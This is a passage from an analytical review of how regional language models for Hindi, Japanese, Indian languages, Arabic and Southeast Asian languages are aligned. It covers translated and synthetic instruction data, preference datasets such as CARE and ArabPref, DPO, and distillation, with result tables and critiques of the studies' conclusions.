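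| Fine-tuning data | Preference data | Chat, original base | Chat, Hindi-pretrained base | Facts, original base | Facts, Hindi-pretrained base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1.92 | 3.81 | 2.66 | 4.12 |
| English and Hindi | English | 2.73 | 4.28 | 3.20 | 4.06 |
| English | English and Hindi | 1.88 | 4.30 | 2.80 | 4.10 |
| English and Hindi | English and Hindi | 2.51 | 4.25 | 3.14 | 4.13 |

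For the base model pretrained on Hindi, translated fine-tuning data raised the chat score from 3.81 to 4.28 when the preference data were all in English, but made no difference when the preference data included Hindi. The model evidently benefited from seeing some Hindi during alignment, whether in the fine-tuning data or the preference data.

The results were different for knowledge of India, where the Hindi-pretrained base scored between 4.06 and 4.13 whatever the alignment data. On the original base, translated fine-tuning data raised the score in Hindi from 2.66 to 3.20, but the score on the English version of the same questions barely changed, from 3.89 to 3.86. The model had probably become better at stating in Hindi what it already knew in English.

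Paul and colleagues later returned to the Hindi-pretrained base model. In their main comparison they left out preference training, so any Hindi in the alignment data came from fine-tuning. They kept 200,000 English examples in each run and varied the amount of translated Hindi. With English alone, the model scored 3.71 for chat, 30.1 per cent on Hindi mathematics problems and 44.2 per cent on instruction following. Adding 20,000 examples translated by Llama raised the scores to 4.12 for chat, 38.7 per cent for mathematics and 45.4 per cent for instruction following. The chat score levelled off at 4.29 with 40,000 to 60,000 translated examples.

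The two studies therefore agree more than their summaries suggest. Translated data barely changed the model's result on the instruction-following test, which consists of 848 prompts that Hindi specialists wrote, with requirements that a program can verify. English examples had already taught the model most of what it needed to meet formal requirements in a Hindi prompt. But translated data helped with mathematics and with the quality of longer answers.

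English examples also remained useful. With 20,000 Hindi examples and no English, the model scored 4.02 for chat, above the English-only run, but only 29.5 per cent in mathematics and 36.6 per cent on instruction following. The best chat score without preference training, 4.35, came from 80,000 Hindi examples and no English.

The choice of translator mattered less than Paul and colleagues claim when they conclude that Llama's translations consistently beat those from Google's translation service. Llama's were generally better in the smaller runs, but with 200,000 unfiltered Hindi examples, Google's gave better scores on three of the four tests.

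None of these runs used instructions from Hindi speakers, so the experiments measure what Hindi text adds to alignment but not what Indian content would add.

### Japanese requests with a foreign model's answers

The Swallow team combined translated requests with generated answers. Ma and colleagues began with a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They removed the conversations that its creators had flagged as toxic, kept the opening request from each of the others, and discarded duplicates. This left 453,889 requests, which they translated into Japanese with DeepL. Gemma 2 27B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B then answered the translated requests.

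The team fine-tuned five base models on each set of answers. When trained on Gemma's answers, four of the five scored higher on a Japanese conversation test than the versions their own developers had released. Swallow scored 6.23 out of 10, compared with 5.33 for its developers' version, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B scored 6.39, compared with 6.13. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, which scored 6.49, compared with 6.75 for Google's version. All five scored far higher with Gemma's answers than with an older Japanese set of 52,002 examples generated by GPT-4, which gave Swallow a score of 4.53.

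Swallow scored 5.18 when trained on Llama's answers to the same requests. Changing the teacher thus moved the score by more than a point, compared with about 0.6 points for continued pretraining on Japanese. Yet Gemma itself scored only about 0.3 points higher than Llama as a Japanese assistant. In English, Llama was the stronger assistant, and its answers usually made better training data. A team can't assume that the largest available model will be the best teacher in its language.

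In English experiments, training on requests from real users gave better results than training on requests invented by a model, when the number of examples and the model writing the answers were the same. The scores were 6.20 against 5.61 with 49,052 examples answered by Llama, and 6.50 against 5.82 with 200,000 examples answered by Gemma. This is a reason to collect real questions from Japanese or Indonesian users, even if a foreign model answers them. Ma and colleagues translated English requests because large collections in other languages did not exist.

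The improvement in conversation did not extend to cultural knowledge, which still depended on continued pretraining. These results date from March 2025, and Swallow has since moved to newer base models, so the scores may not apply to its current models.

### Generating examples from local documents

A developer who wants local content can give a model documents about the place and have it write both requests and responses. Updesh, which Chitale and colleagues built for 13 Indian languages, is the best-known dataset in these projects presented as "culturally grounded", but most of it is translation. Of its about 9.5 million examples, 7.32 million are English reasoning exercises or their translations by Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers reasoned that mathematics and logic depend little on culture.

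Alibaba's Qwen3-235B generated the other 2.15 million examples from Wikipedia pages in the language concerned. For creative writing examples, it turned a page into a story, then wrote a prompt that could have led to it. To add coverage of customs, the team followed Wikipedia's "Culture of India" categories two or three levels down and gathered 26,800 items on subjects such as festivals, food, architecture and religious practice. The 374,400 examples based on these items make up about 4 per cent of Updesh.

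One automatic filter checked the language and another looked for excessive repetition. They removed less than 2 per cent of most categories but 17 per cent of the translations from English, largely because the model kept writing Bengali when asked for Assamese, which uses a similar script.

Native speakers of five of the languages then rated 2,000 items from the Wikipedia-based part on several scales from 0 to 2. Only 27 of the roughly 10,000 ratings were zeros. GPT-4o rated the same items and agreed with the speakers 96 to 98 per cent of the time on whether a text was toxic, but only 45 to 60 per cent of the time on matters such as fluency and whether a character in a dialogue stayed consistent.

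Chitale and colleagues compared Updesh with IndicAlign, Aya (a multilingual collection of crowdsourced and translated examples) and Bactrian-X (a translation of two English instruction sets) by fine-tuning the same base models on each. Updesh gave the best score on seven of 12 standard tests with Llama 3.1 8B and on eight with Microsoft's Phi-4.

The more relevant test used everyday questions from Indian communities. GPT-4o compared two models' answers almost 92,000 times, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They did this only for Phi-4.

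| Data used to fine-tune Phi-4 | Elo rating | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Updesh, shorter training sequences | 1,696 | 71.1% |
| IndicAlign | 1,659 | 66.9% |
| Updesh, standard | 1,607 | 61.8% |
| Updesh, translated part only | 1,537 | 46.4% |
| Updesh, Wikipedia-based part only | 1,483 | 52.1% |
| Bactrian-X | 1,311 | 26.2% |
| Aya | 1,208 | 8.8% |

Updesh's lead over IndicAlign is small and fragile. With a gap of 37 points, the stronger model should win about 55 per cent of the time. The two models also differed in both data and maximum training sequence length, which the researchers had halved to 32,000 tokens for the winning Updesh version. The ranking includes no IndicAlign model with that setting, and at the standard length IndicAlign beat Updesh. GPT-4o judged all the comparisons, and its ratings of language quality had often differed from those of native speakers.

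The lead over Aya and Bactrian-X is too large to dismiss in this way, but it doesn't show that Indian content was the cause. The collections also differ in the strength of the models that wrote or translated them, in their tasks and, to a lesser extent, in their languages.

Chitale and colleagues also trained models on each part of Updesh separately. Phi-4 scored 28.6 on text generation before any fine-tuning, 32.0 after training on the Wikipedia-based part and 1.8 after training on the translated part. They conclude that generating data from local sources is superior to "naive translation", but their generation tests consist of translating and summarizing, and only the Wikipedia-based part contained exercises in those skills. On the community questions, neither part was clearly better. The model trained on the Wikipedia-based part won more of its comparisons, the one trained on the translated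 part got the higher Elo rating, and the one trained on both did better than either.

Generated data also have faults that are harder to notice. For the last phase of Jais 3's continued pretraining, the team used a model to write multiple-choice questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 38 to 57 per cent of them, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance. A model can learn to pick the longest option instead of learning the subject. The team did not fix this because it would have had to rewrite the options.

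### How Jais 3 generates and checks country knowledge

The Jais 3 developers checked their facts more carefully. Their country-knowledge set has 1.38 million questions and answers about the 22 member states of the Arab League, on subjects from politics and geography to food, folklore and customs. About 70 per cent are in the dialect of the country concerned, and the rest are in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Those about Somalia, Djibouti and Comoros are all in Modern Standard Arabic.

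To generate an example about Tunisian food, for instance, Gemma 4 receives the country, dialect and topic and writes a first-person question such as a student or traveller might ask. The question may call for a fact, an explanation, a comparison, an opinion, a list or advice about a situation. The same model then reasons about the question and answers it in Tunisian Arabic.

Simple rules remove refusals and answers that are empty, repetitive, cut short or less than 55 per cent Arabic. Gemma grades most of the remaining examples, and the team keeps those that score at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion. Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 then separately check the facts in every example without consulting outside sources.

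The team rejects an example at this stage only if both models flag it. This keeps good examples that one model wrongly flags, as Qwen in particular tended to do with answers in dialect. It also lets some errors through, since examples flagged only by Gemma were more likely to contain a real mistake, usually a fact attached to the wrong person or place.

Two models can also make the same factual error, or both be out of date. The team therefore checks answers on the most error-prone topics against a fixed copy of Arabic Wikipedia. A search program finds 150 passages for each question, and another program narrows them to seven. Qwen compares the answer with these passages. If it finds a fault, Gemma rewrites the answer using only the passages, and Qwen checks it again. When Wikipedia has nothing useful, the system searches the web. The team sets aside any answer that still lacks support.

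Finally, Gemma checks that each answer is natural Arabic in the requested dialect and fits the accompanying reasoning. Answers that cannot be verified stay in the set only if the question was not factual.

The Wikipedia stage is a serious attempt to deal with invented facts, but only 220,511 examples, about 16 per cent of the set, went through it. The accuracy of the rest depends on what Gemma and Qwen learned about the Arab world in training.

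### How local is data that Gemma and Qwen write?

Arabic instruction, culture and safety data make up 25.1 per cent of the tokens in Jais 3's fine-tuning mixture, and replay of K2 Horizon's earlier training data makes up another 25 per cent. Most of the remainder is questions about long documents, English instructions, and examples of using software tools. The country-knowledge set accounts for only 1.6 per cent of the tokens and the safety sets for about 0.2 per cent, so most of the Arabic data must be more general.

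Across the projects, native speakers wrote little of the data directly.

| Data | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the responses | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow experiment | Chatbot users, in DeepL translation | Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 | Removal of toxic requests, duplicates and overlong answers |
| Updesh, translated part | English datasets, in Llama translation | The same | Language and repetition filters; translation of samples back into English |
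| Updesh, Wikipedia-based part | Qwen3 | Qwen3 | The same filters; native speakers for 2,000 items |
| Jais 2, recipes | The developers, as templates | Recipe text, in templates | Removal of recipes that match test questions |
| Jais 3, country knowledge | Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6; Wikipedia for 16% |

The SEA-LION version 3 model that AI Singapore built on Google's Gemma 2 also learned about Southeast Asia partly from examples that a larger Google model had generated.

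Foreign authorship matters least for facts that come from a document. Jais 3's training data include 98,400 questions on law, finance and medicine, based on public Arabic sources such as Kuwaiti and Egyptian legislation. The model that writes each question must first quote the sentence that supports the answer, so a deadline in Kuwaiti law should be the same whichever model writes the question. Foreign authorship also matters little for Arabic spelling and grammar when a program can check them. Another Jais 3 set contains 43,780 prompts with requirements that no translation from English would contain, such as an exact number of *hamza* signs.

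Natural wording is harder to guarantee. In the country-knowledge set, Gemma makes the final judgment on whether its own Tunisian Arabic sounds natural, and *Jais 3* describes no review of the set by speakers of the dialects. GPT-4o agreed poorly with native speakers on fluency in Indian languages, which is some reason to distrust Gemma's judgment here, although Gemma 4 is newer and Arabic has far more text online than Assamese.

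The claim to be local is weakest where an answer involves judgement. Wikipedia could confirm that Thais consider the head the most respected part of the body, but not whether an assistant should warn a traveller about this firmly, mention it in passing or wait to be asked. The Jais 3 pipeline keeps unverifiable answers only when the question is non-factual, which is a sensible rule for accuracy. But Omanis and Californians might want different answers to non-factual questions, and only other models check whether Gemma's answers to them are good.

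A regional model can still learn something useful this way. Gemma may hold more information about Oman than the base model does, and passages from Wikipedia can correct Gemma's errors. But a model trained to imitate Gemma's answers has no obvious way to reflect Omani manners and opinions better than Gemma does. None of these projects has tested this directly by collecting answers to the same local questions from Omanis and from Gemma, then training a copy of the same base model on each set.

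## Preference data and preference training

Preference data could supply the local judgement missing from instruction data written by foreign models. Choosing between two answers is quicker than writing a good one, and an Omani can pick the answer that fits Omani manners even if a foreign model wrote both. In practice, however, people from elsewhere or AI models sometimes make the choices.

### How a choice becomes a training signal

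To make a preference pair, developers have one or more models write candidate answers to a prompt. A judge, who may be a person or another model, compares the answers according to written instructions. The criterion may be fluency, helpfulness or fit with local custom. The developers then keep a preferred answer and a rejected one, without recording the reason for the choice in the pair.

DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training. For a prompt x and an answer y, the log-ratio measures how far training has changed the probability of that answer:

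r(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The smaller the constant β is, the further the probabilities must move from the reference to reduce the loss.

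The question about patting a Thai host's child on the head can illustrate the loss, using invented numbers. The preferred answer warns against patting the child, and the rejected one calls it a friendly gesture. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If some training moves the log-ratio to +2 for the warning and −3 for the other answer, the warning becomes about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the other answer about a twentieth as probable. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, which β = 0.1 scales down to a margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474.

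Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, because only the difference counts. Both answers would then be less probable than before, and the model would have shifted probability to answers that nobody judged. The formula also doesn't measure whether an answer follows local custom. If the winning answers in a data set tend to be longer and better written, the model can reduce its loss by writing longer, better Thai, whether or not it learns anything about the custom concerning heads.

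Some regional projects use variants of DPO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains on single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need paired answers. SimPO (simple preference optimization) works without a reference model.

### Who picks the winner

*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) presents an Indonesian preference data set in which people made every choice. Indonesian speakers wrote or adapted prompts in ten categories, from translation to safety, and five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt. Annotators rated every answer for relevance and fluency and picked an overall favourite. The researchers used the results to test judge models but did not train an assistant on them, so nobody yet knows how training on IndoPref would change a model's behaviour.

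Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) built *CARE*, a preference data set about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. They first had native speakers search existing data sets for questions about culture. Few qualified. The speakers kept 457 of the 14,210 Arabic examples in the Aya collection, for example. They then searched social media for posts about culture shock and wrote 646 new questions about customs that locals take for granted. Nine models answered all the questions, and native speakers ranked the answers by cultural appropriateness and rated them from 1 to 10.

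People had a smaller role in building ArabPref, a preference dataset on manners in the 22 Arab League countries. For *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write both answers in each pair from English-language sources such as travel guides. The preferred answer describes what the source recommends, as Gemini understood it, and the other describes what to avoid. Native speakers checked the test data, but the researchers report no such check of the training pairs.

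The company Krutrim AI built Pragyaan-Align, which covers ten Indian languages equally. Its prompts come from English data sets or from a model's variations on them (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025). Models translate the prompts and responses, and annotators correct the language and adapt the content. For example, a model asked for a small herb to plant in the backyard might suggest thyme or rosemary, where an Indian user would expect holy basil or curry leaves. The main text of the paper, *Pragyaan*, describes this editing in detail but does not specify who or what decides which response is preferred.

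AI Singapore used a dataset called SEA-Preference for version 3 of SEA-LION. In their paper, Ng and colleagues refer readers to a model card for the dataset's contents and report neither its size nor the source of its labels.

NVIDIA trained its Hindi model on about 200,000 English preference pairs and 60,000 Hindi translations of such pairs. Joshi and colleagues filtered the translations by translating them back into English. Each translated pair keeps the label of its English original, so nobody chose between the Hindi answers.

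| Data set | Size | Source of prompts | Who chose the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndoPref | 522 prompts, 4,099 pairs | Indonesian speakers | 17 Indonesian annotators |
| CARE | 3,490 questions, 31,700 answers | Existing data sets and native speakers | Native speakers |
| ArabPref | 31,060 training pairs, half English and half Arabic | English-language guides, through Gemini | The guides, through Gemini |
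| Pragyaan-Align | 100,000 pairs | English data sets and a model's variations on them | Main text does not say |
| SEA-Preference | Paper does not say | Paper does not say | Paper does not say |
| NVIDIA's Hindi pairs | 60,000 pairs | English data, translated | Whoever labelled the English pairs |

### Before and after the preference stage

Ng and colleagues report scores for SEA-LION version 3 from just before and after its preference training, which used SimPO. They prioritized conversation, and conversation scores rose in all three languages tested.

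| SEA-HELM score | Llama version, before | Llama version, after | Gemma version, before | Gemma version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, Indonesian | 56.38 | 68.20 | 66.45 | 68.89 |
| Conversation, Vietnamese | 59.32 | 64.68 | 64.47 | 73.67 |
| Conversation, Thai | 58.86 | 64.92 | 65.00 | 73.51 |
| Instruction following, Thai | 78.00 | 68.00 | 82.00 | 78.00 |
| Language tasks, Tamil | 35.40 | 26.40 | 60.41 | 57.38 |
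| Overall average | 58.01 | 51.30 | 69.26 | 69.37 |

The researchers describe the accompanying losses as minor, which is fair for the Gemma version but not for the Llama version, whose average score fell by 6.7 points and whose Tamil score fell by a quarter. They then merged the Llama version with other models, which raised both scores above their levels before the drop.

Ng and colleagues say that the stage encourages longer, more helpful and more sensitive answers. The English results are consistent with a general change of style. The Llama version's score on hard English mathematics rose from 19.94 to 26.59, while its score on English instruction following fell from 82.61 to 75.76. Preferences about Southeast Asian customs are unlikely to improve English mathematics, but writing out more steps might. None of these tests measures whether people in the region find the answers more fitting.

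Joshi and colleagues don't report on a version of the Hindi model without preference training, so their results show only the effect of adding translated preference pairs to the English ones. On open-ended Hindi questions, the translated pairs helped only the Hindi-pretrained model, and only when its fine-tuning had been entirely in English. They probably gave the model practice in answering in Hindi, but they couldn't have taught it what Hindi speakers prefer.

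The results for Pragyaan-Align are less informative. Rachamalla and colleagues applied DPO to Krutrim's own 12-billion-parameter model and to Llama 3 8B, then had a model judge compare answers from before and after the training. The Krutrim model won or drew 60.4 per cent of the time and lost 29.9 per cent, and in the remaining cases both answers were poor. The researchers count wins and draws together, so the model may not have improved at all. If half of the 60.4 per cent were draws, the new version won about as often as it lost.

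### Local pairs against general ones

Comparing a model before and after training on local preferences can't separate the effect of local judgement from that of preference training in general. Guo and colleagues came closer to separating them by training copies of four chat models on either CARE or a translated general set. The general set in the table below is UltraFeedback, a synthetic English collection about truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4o used human reference answers to grade the models' answers to 150 questions about each culture on a scale of 1 to 10.

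| Model | Arabic, before | Arabic, general pairs | Arabic, CARE | Chinese, before | Chinese, general pairs | Chinese, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

In Chinese, CARE worked clearly better than the general pairs for Gemma and Llama. In Arabic, the general pairs improved Llama as much as CARE did, and gave Gemma most of the gain it got from CARE. Much of the improvement on questions about Arab culture therefore required no judgement about Arab culture. The researchers stress that CARE did better than general sets with 3 to 17 times as many pairs, but that ratio applies only to Arabic and Japanese. The general Chinese sets were at most about a third larger than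 CARE's set of 1,513 Chinese training questions, and one was smaller.

Training Gemma to imitate good answers from CARE through supervised fine-tuning left its Chinese score almost unchanged and cut its Japanese score from 5.09 to 3.49, while DPO on the same questions raised both. Guo and colleagues conclude that human preferences are more useful than demonstrations alone.

The pairs suggest another explanation. Each one sets the highest-rated answer to a question against the lowest-rated, and the models that wrote the answers differed enormously in ability. On the Arabic test, GPT-4o averaged 8.05 and Mistral 7B 2.11. Many pairs probably contrast a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a model can do well by writing more like GPT-4o. To isolate the annotators' contribution, researchers would need native speakers and a foreign model to label separate copies of the same answers.

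CARE also shows how much preference training depends on a model's existing knowledge. Mistral's score on questions about particular things in Chinese culture, such as dishes or historical figures, fell from 3.03 to 2.43 after CARE training. In Japanese, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.63 to 3.11, while the Swallow model built on it rose from 5.69 to 6.01. Swallow's initial advantage over Llama, which comes from both continued pretraining and instruction tuning, is several times larger than either model's gain from preference training. On the Gemma version of Swallow, CARE added only 0.10.

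Guo and colleagues trained Llama on equal numbers of preference pairs about its users' own culture, about foreign cultures or about both. The mixture produced the highest scores on local questions, even higher than the purely local pairs.

### ArabPref

ArabPref is the most direct test of local preference data on a regional model. Most of the researchers work at MBZUAI, the university behind Jais. They trained copies of three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Jais-adapted 7B. The last of these is older and smaller than the Jais 2 models.

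The pairs cover 200 topics, from greetings and dress to tipping and mourning visits. One prompt is about gifts when visiting a family in Egypt. The preferred answer recommends something small, such as pastries or fruit, and the rejected one describes arriving empty-handed or bringing something extravagant. Each pair applies to one country, so the set can reflect differences between Arab countries. For instance, holding hands in public is generally acceptable in Lebanon, but the preferred answers for Egypt advise against it.

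Many of these are questions a visitor would ask. An Egyptian might well agree with the advice on gifts but would be unlikely to need it. This is to be expected, since Liang and colleagues used travel blogs, etiquette guides and official travel advice, including pages from the American, British and Canadian governments. Their country-specific pages cover only 13 of the 22 countries. The other nine account for 29 per cent of the training pairs, and their material came from general pages about the Arab world and from CultureBank, a collection based on online communities.

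The checks on the test data suggest how many training pairs may be wrong. Native speakers rejected 15 per cent of the English test pairs overall, but 63 per cent of those about Djibouti and 78 per cent of those about Somalia. If the training pairs are no better, about 380 of the 488 about Somalia would fail the same check.

GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy (fluency and grammar). The table gives the average of the three grades for models trained with DPO. The test topics for each country did not appear in its training pairs.

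| Preference data | Llama, English | Llama, Arabic | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.98 | 3.74 | 3.54 |
| CARE, Arabic part | 3.92 | 3.30 | 4.30 | 4.11 | 4.18 | 3.71 |
| ArabPref, English half | 3.53 | 3.17 | 4.56 | 4.10 | 4.34 | 4.20 |
| ArabPref, Arabic half | 3.47 | 3.08 | 4.63 | 3.96 | 4.30 | 4.14 |
| ArabPref, both halves | 3.78 | 3.59 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 4.53 | 4.31 |
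| ArabPref and CARE | 3.91 | 3.69 | 4.18 | 4.25 | 4.60 | 4.34 |

ArabPref raised Jais's score the most, by almost 0.8 points in both languages, so even a model made for Arabic could still improve considerably at answering such questions.

Unexpectedly, when the test questions were in Arabic, all three models did slightly better after training on the English half of the pairs than on the Arabic half. Llama trained on the Arabic half even scored below the untrained version. A model translated the pairs from English into Arabic, so clumsy translation may be to blame. Still, the results don't support the idea that preference data must be in the local language to affect how a model performs in that language.

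Llama and Jais did best when trained on both halves of the data. Liang and colleagues attribute this to transfer between languages, but the combined set is twice as large as either half and each model made three passes through it, so the additional training could explain the gain equally well.

Qwen, by contrast, scored lower after training on both halves than on the English half alone, whichever language the questions were in. The researchers suggest that the two languages interfere with each other in this model. Qwen also had the highest Arabic score before training, so it had less to gain. The results also depended on the training method. With KTO, the same combined data raised Qwen to 4.55 in English and 4.38 in Arabic, while Jais, which had gained much from DPO, reached only 3.69 and 3.77. A team that tried one method on one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the data.

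### What the ArabPref tests leave open

Liang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers. Models trained with DPO on ArabPref and CARE together won more often than those trained on CARE alone in five of six match-ups. The widest gap was for Jais in English, where the combined version won 58.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 30.3 per cent. In a similar test of supervised fine-tuning, models trained on the combined data won more often than those trained on PALM, an Arabic instruction set, in all six match-ups, though Qwen in English won only 48.2 per cent and lost 46.3 per cent.

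The exception in the DPO comparison was Jais in Arabic, where CARE alone beat the combined version by 49.6 to 42.6 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's grades, which were 4.34 for the combined version and 3.71 for the CARE version. On a separate multiple-choice test about Arab manners, Jais answered 39.4 per cent of the Arabic questions correctly before training, 45.6 per cent after training on CARE and 43.1 per cent after training on both sets. For an Arabic model answering in Arabic, CARE alone, the much smaller set that people labelled, therefore did better on two of the three measures.

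ArabPref alone raised Arabic multiple-choice scores by only 0.8 points for Jais and 0.4 for Qwen, compared with 3.0 and 3.7 points in English. The grades for written answers may therefore reflect a change in how the models present advice more than in what they know.

The researchers repeated the test on Qwen with DPO, using a sample of 30 ArabPref pairs per country, to check that the benefit of adding ArabPref to CARE did not come from size alone. Adding the sample to CARE raised the English score from 4.30 to 4.40 but lowered the Arabic score from 4.11 to 3.96. Training on the sample alone gave slightly lower scores than training on CARE in both languages.

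GPT-4o's grades also don't seem to separate cultural appropriateness from general quality. In 52 of the 54 results for the three models, the quality grade was between 0.11 and 0.31 points above the cultural grade, although both ranged over more than a point. Repeated grading gave nearly identical results, but a consistent judge can still fail to distinguish a courteous answer from a well-informed one. On a sample from five countries, GPT-4o's cultural grades for Arabic answers had a rank correlation of 0.67 with native speakers' grades.

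GPT-4o graded each answer with a reference answer to hand, apparently the preferred answer from the test pair. Gemini wrote these reference answers from the same kinds of sources as the training pairs. A model trained on ArabPref learns to write advice in this style, so it may have received higher grades than a model trained on CARE because of its style rather than its knowledge of customs.

The most important omission from ArabPref is a training run with general preference pairs. ArabPref shows that pairs about manners can improve a small chat model's answers on topics the pairs don't cover, at least as judged by GPT-4o. But in tests by Guo and colleagues, general pairs helped Llama in Arabic as much as CARE did, so the Arab content of ArabPref may account for much less than the whole gain.

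### Where the labels mislead

A team that can't afford local annotators may use a foreign model as the judge, and IndoPref shows how often such a judge would disagree with Indonesians. Wiyono and colleagues gave 12 models its pairs of answers and asked which one people had preferred. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing correctly 74.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 69.8 per cent, but only 63.5 per cent when the instructions were also in Indonesian. GPT-4.1 was right 54.8 per cent of the time on translation and 62.1 per cent on safety prompts. Newer models may do better.

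Random errors of this size do limited damage. If 30 per cent of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which still favours the answer that most people chose. Consistent errors do more damage, because if a judge always prefers an American's direct reply to an Indonesian's more roundabout one, every such label pushes the model towards directness.

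Another problem is that these datasets rely on very few local annotators. CARE's main annotators were two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers. ArabPref had two or three for each country, and IndoPref had 17, of whom 11 were students. Agreement between annotators was high on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. CARE scored between 0.84 and 0.92, and IndoPref scored 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. But this only shows that similar people make similar choices. CARE's annotators were university students or graduates, many of whom had lived abroad, and a farmer in Upper Egypt might choose differently.

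Small panels also make the checks hard to interpret. ArabPref's Egyptian annotators accepted all 329 English test pairs about Egypt, while the Tunisian ones rejected 22 per cent of theirs. The Egyptian material may have been better, or the Egyptian annotators may have been less strict.

A model trained on preference data learns only what annotators were instructed to judge, even if the panel is large and representative. IndoPref's annotators judged relevance and fluency. Under their scoring guide, a correct mathematics answer earns 3 out of 5 without working and 5 with complete working. On safety prompts, the top score goes to a neutral reply that avoids controversy and either explains the refusal fully or suggests an alternative. Annotators who follow this guide apply its standard for a good refusal, which may differ from their own.

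Guo and colleagues did ask about culture, but they left out highly controversial topics because people's views on them differ too much. One of their opinion questions is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and a good answer explains that some do and many don't. They excluded a question about whether security concerns over the niqab, a face veil, are exaggerated or justified. A model trained on CARE may get better at describing divided tastes in food, but the data contain no Arab judgement on how it should answer the niqab question.

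## Teacher models, checkable rewards and merging

Native speakers' choices are slow to collect, and some of the newest regional models don't use them. AI Singapore trained version 3 of SEA-LION on preference pairs, but its model card for a May 2026 release, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, describes post-training that "consists solely of distillation and model merging". In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger teacher, here Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters. Other teams reward a model when a program finds its answer correct. These methods replace annotators' judgment of what counts as a good response with a foreign model or an answer key.

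### How SEA-LION-v4.8 learns from its teacher

The teacher model for SEA-LION-v4.8 was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The prompts came from SEA-Instruct, in equal proportions for English and the Southeast Asian languages it covers. Some prompts needed a single reply, while others began a longer conversation, a task with several steps or a debate between assigned personas.

The student answers a prompt, and the training system stores the exact tokens it produced. At each position in that answer, the teacher calculates the probability of every possible next token and passes on the probabilities of its top candidates. The trainer shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student answers new prompts. In the same run, the student also learns from SEA-Instruct's finished responses through ordinary fine-tuning. Post-training the 30-billion-parameter version took 12 hours.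 At the start, 48 GPUs ran the teacher, 16 trained the student and 8 generated its answers.

The student learns from text it wrote itself, which helps it correct its mistakes. If it begins a Burmese answer badly, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from that beginning. A reference answer can't do this because it doesn't contain the mistake.

The loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

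D(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σᵥ p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

Here p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to token v. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal for every token and positive otherwise.

Suppose the student has begun to answer the question about patting a Thai host's child on the head, and only two next tokens are possible. One leads to a warning and the other to reassurance. With invented numbers, the student gives the warning 0.7 and the reassurance 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is

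0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.392 − 0.208 ≈ 0.18

If the student assigns each token a probability of 0.5, the divergence falls to about 0.02. It reaches 0 when the student assigns 0.4 to the warning and 0.6 to the reassurance. The student then reassures visitors more often than it warns them, so training has made it worse by Thai standards. The formula contains no term for Thai custom, and with a teacher that assigned 0.9 to the warning, it would have made the student better.

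Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it heavily penalizes tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. If the teacher gave the warning a probability of only 0.01, reverse KL would be about 2.6, while forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability, would be about 1.1. Reverse KL could penalize local expressions that were rare in the training data of NVIDIA's model, although nobody has measured how often that happens.

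Distillation may preserve more local knowledge than the example suggests, because the teacher's probabilities depend on what the student has already written. If the student's answer begins by saying that Thais especially respect the head, even a teacher that would never have mentioned the custom will probably favour a warning next.

NVIDIA lists ten supported languages for Nemotron 3 Ultra, including Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, but none of the seven Southeast Asian languages in AI Singapore's tests. The model may still handle Indonesian or Vietnamese well. SEA-LION learns from this model, whose own judgements were shaped partly by other models. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning on tasks that included safety and chat, followed by distillation from more than ten specialized teachers.

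### What a teacher passes on without local data

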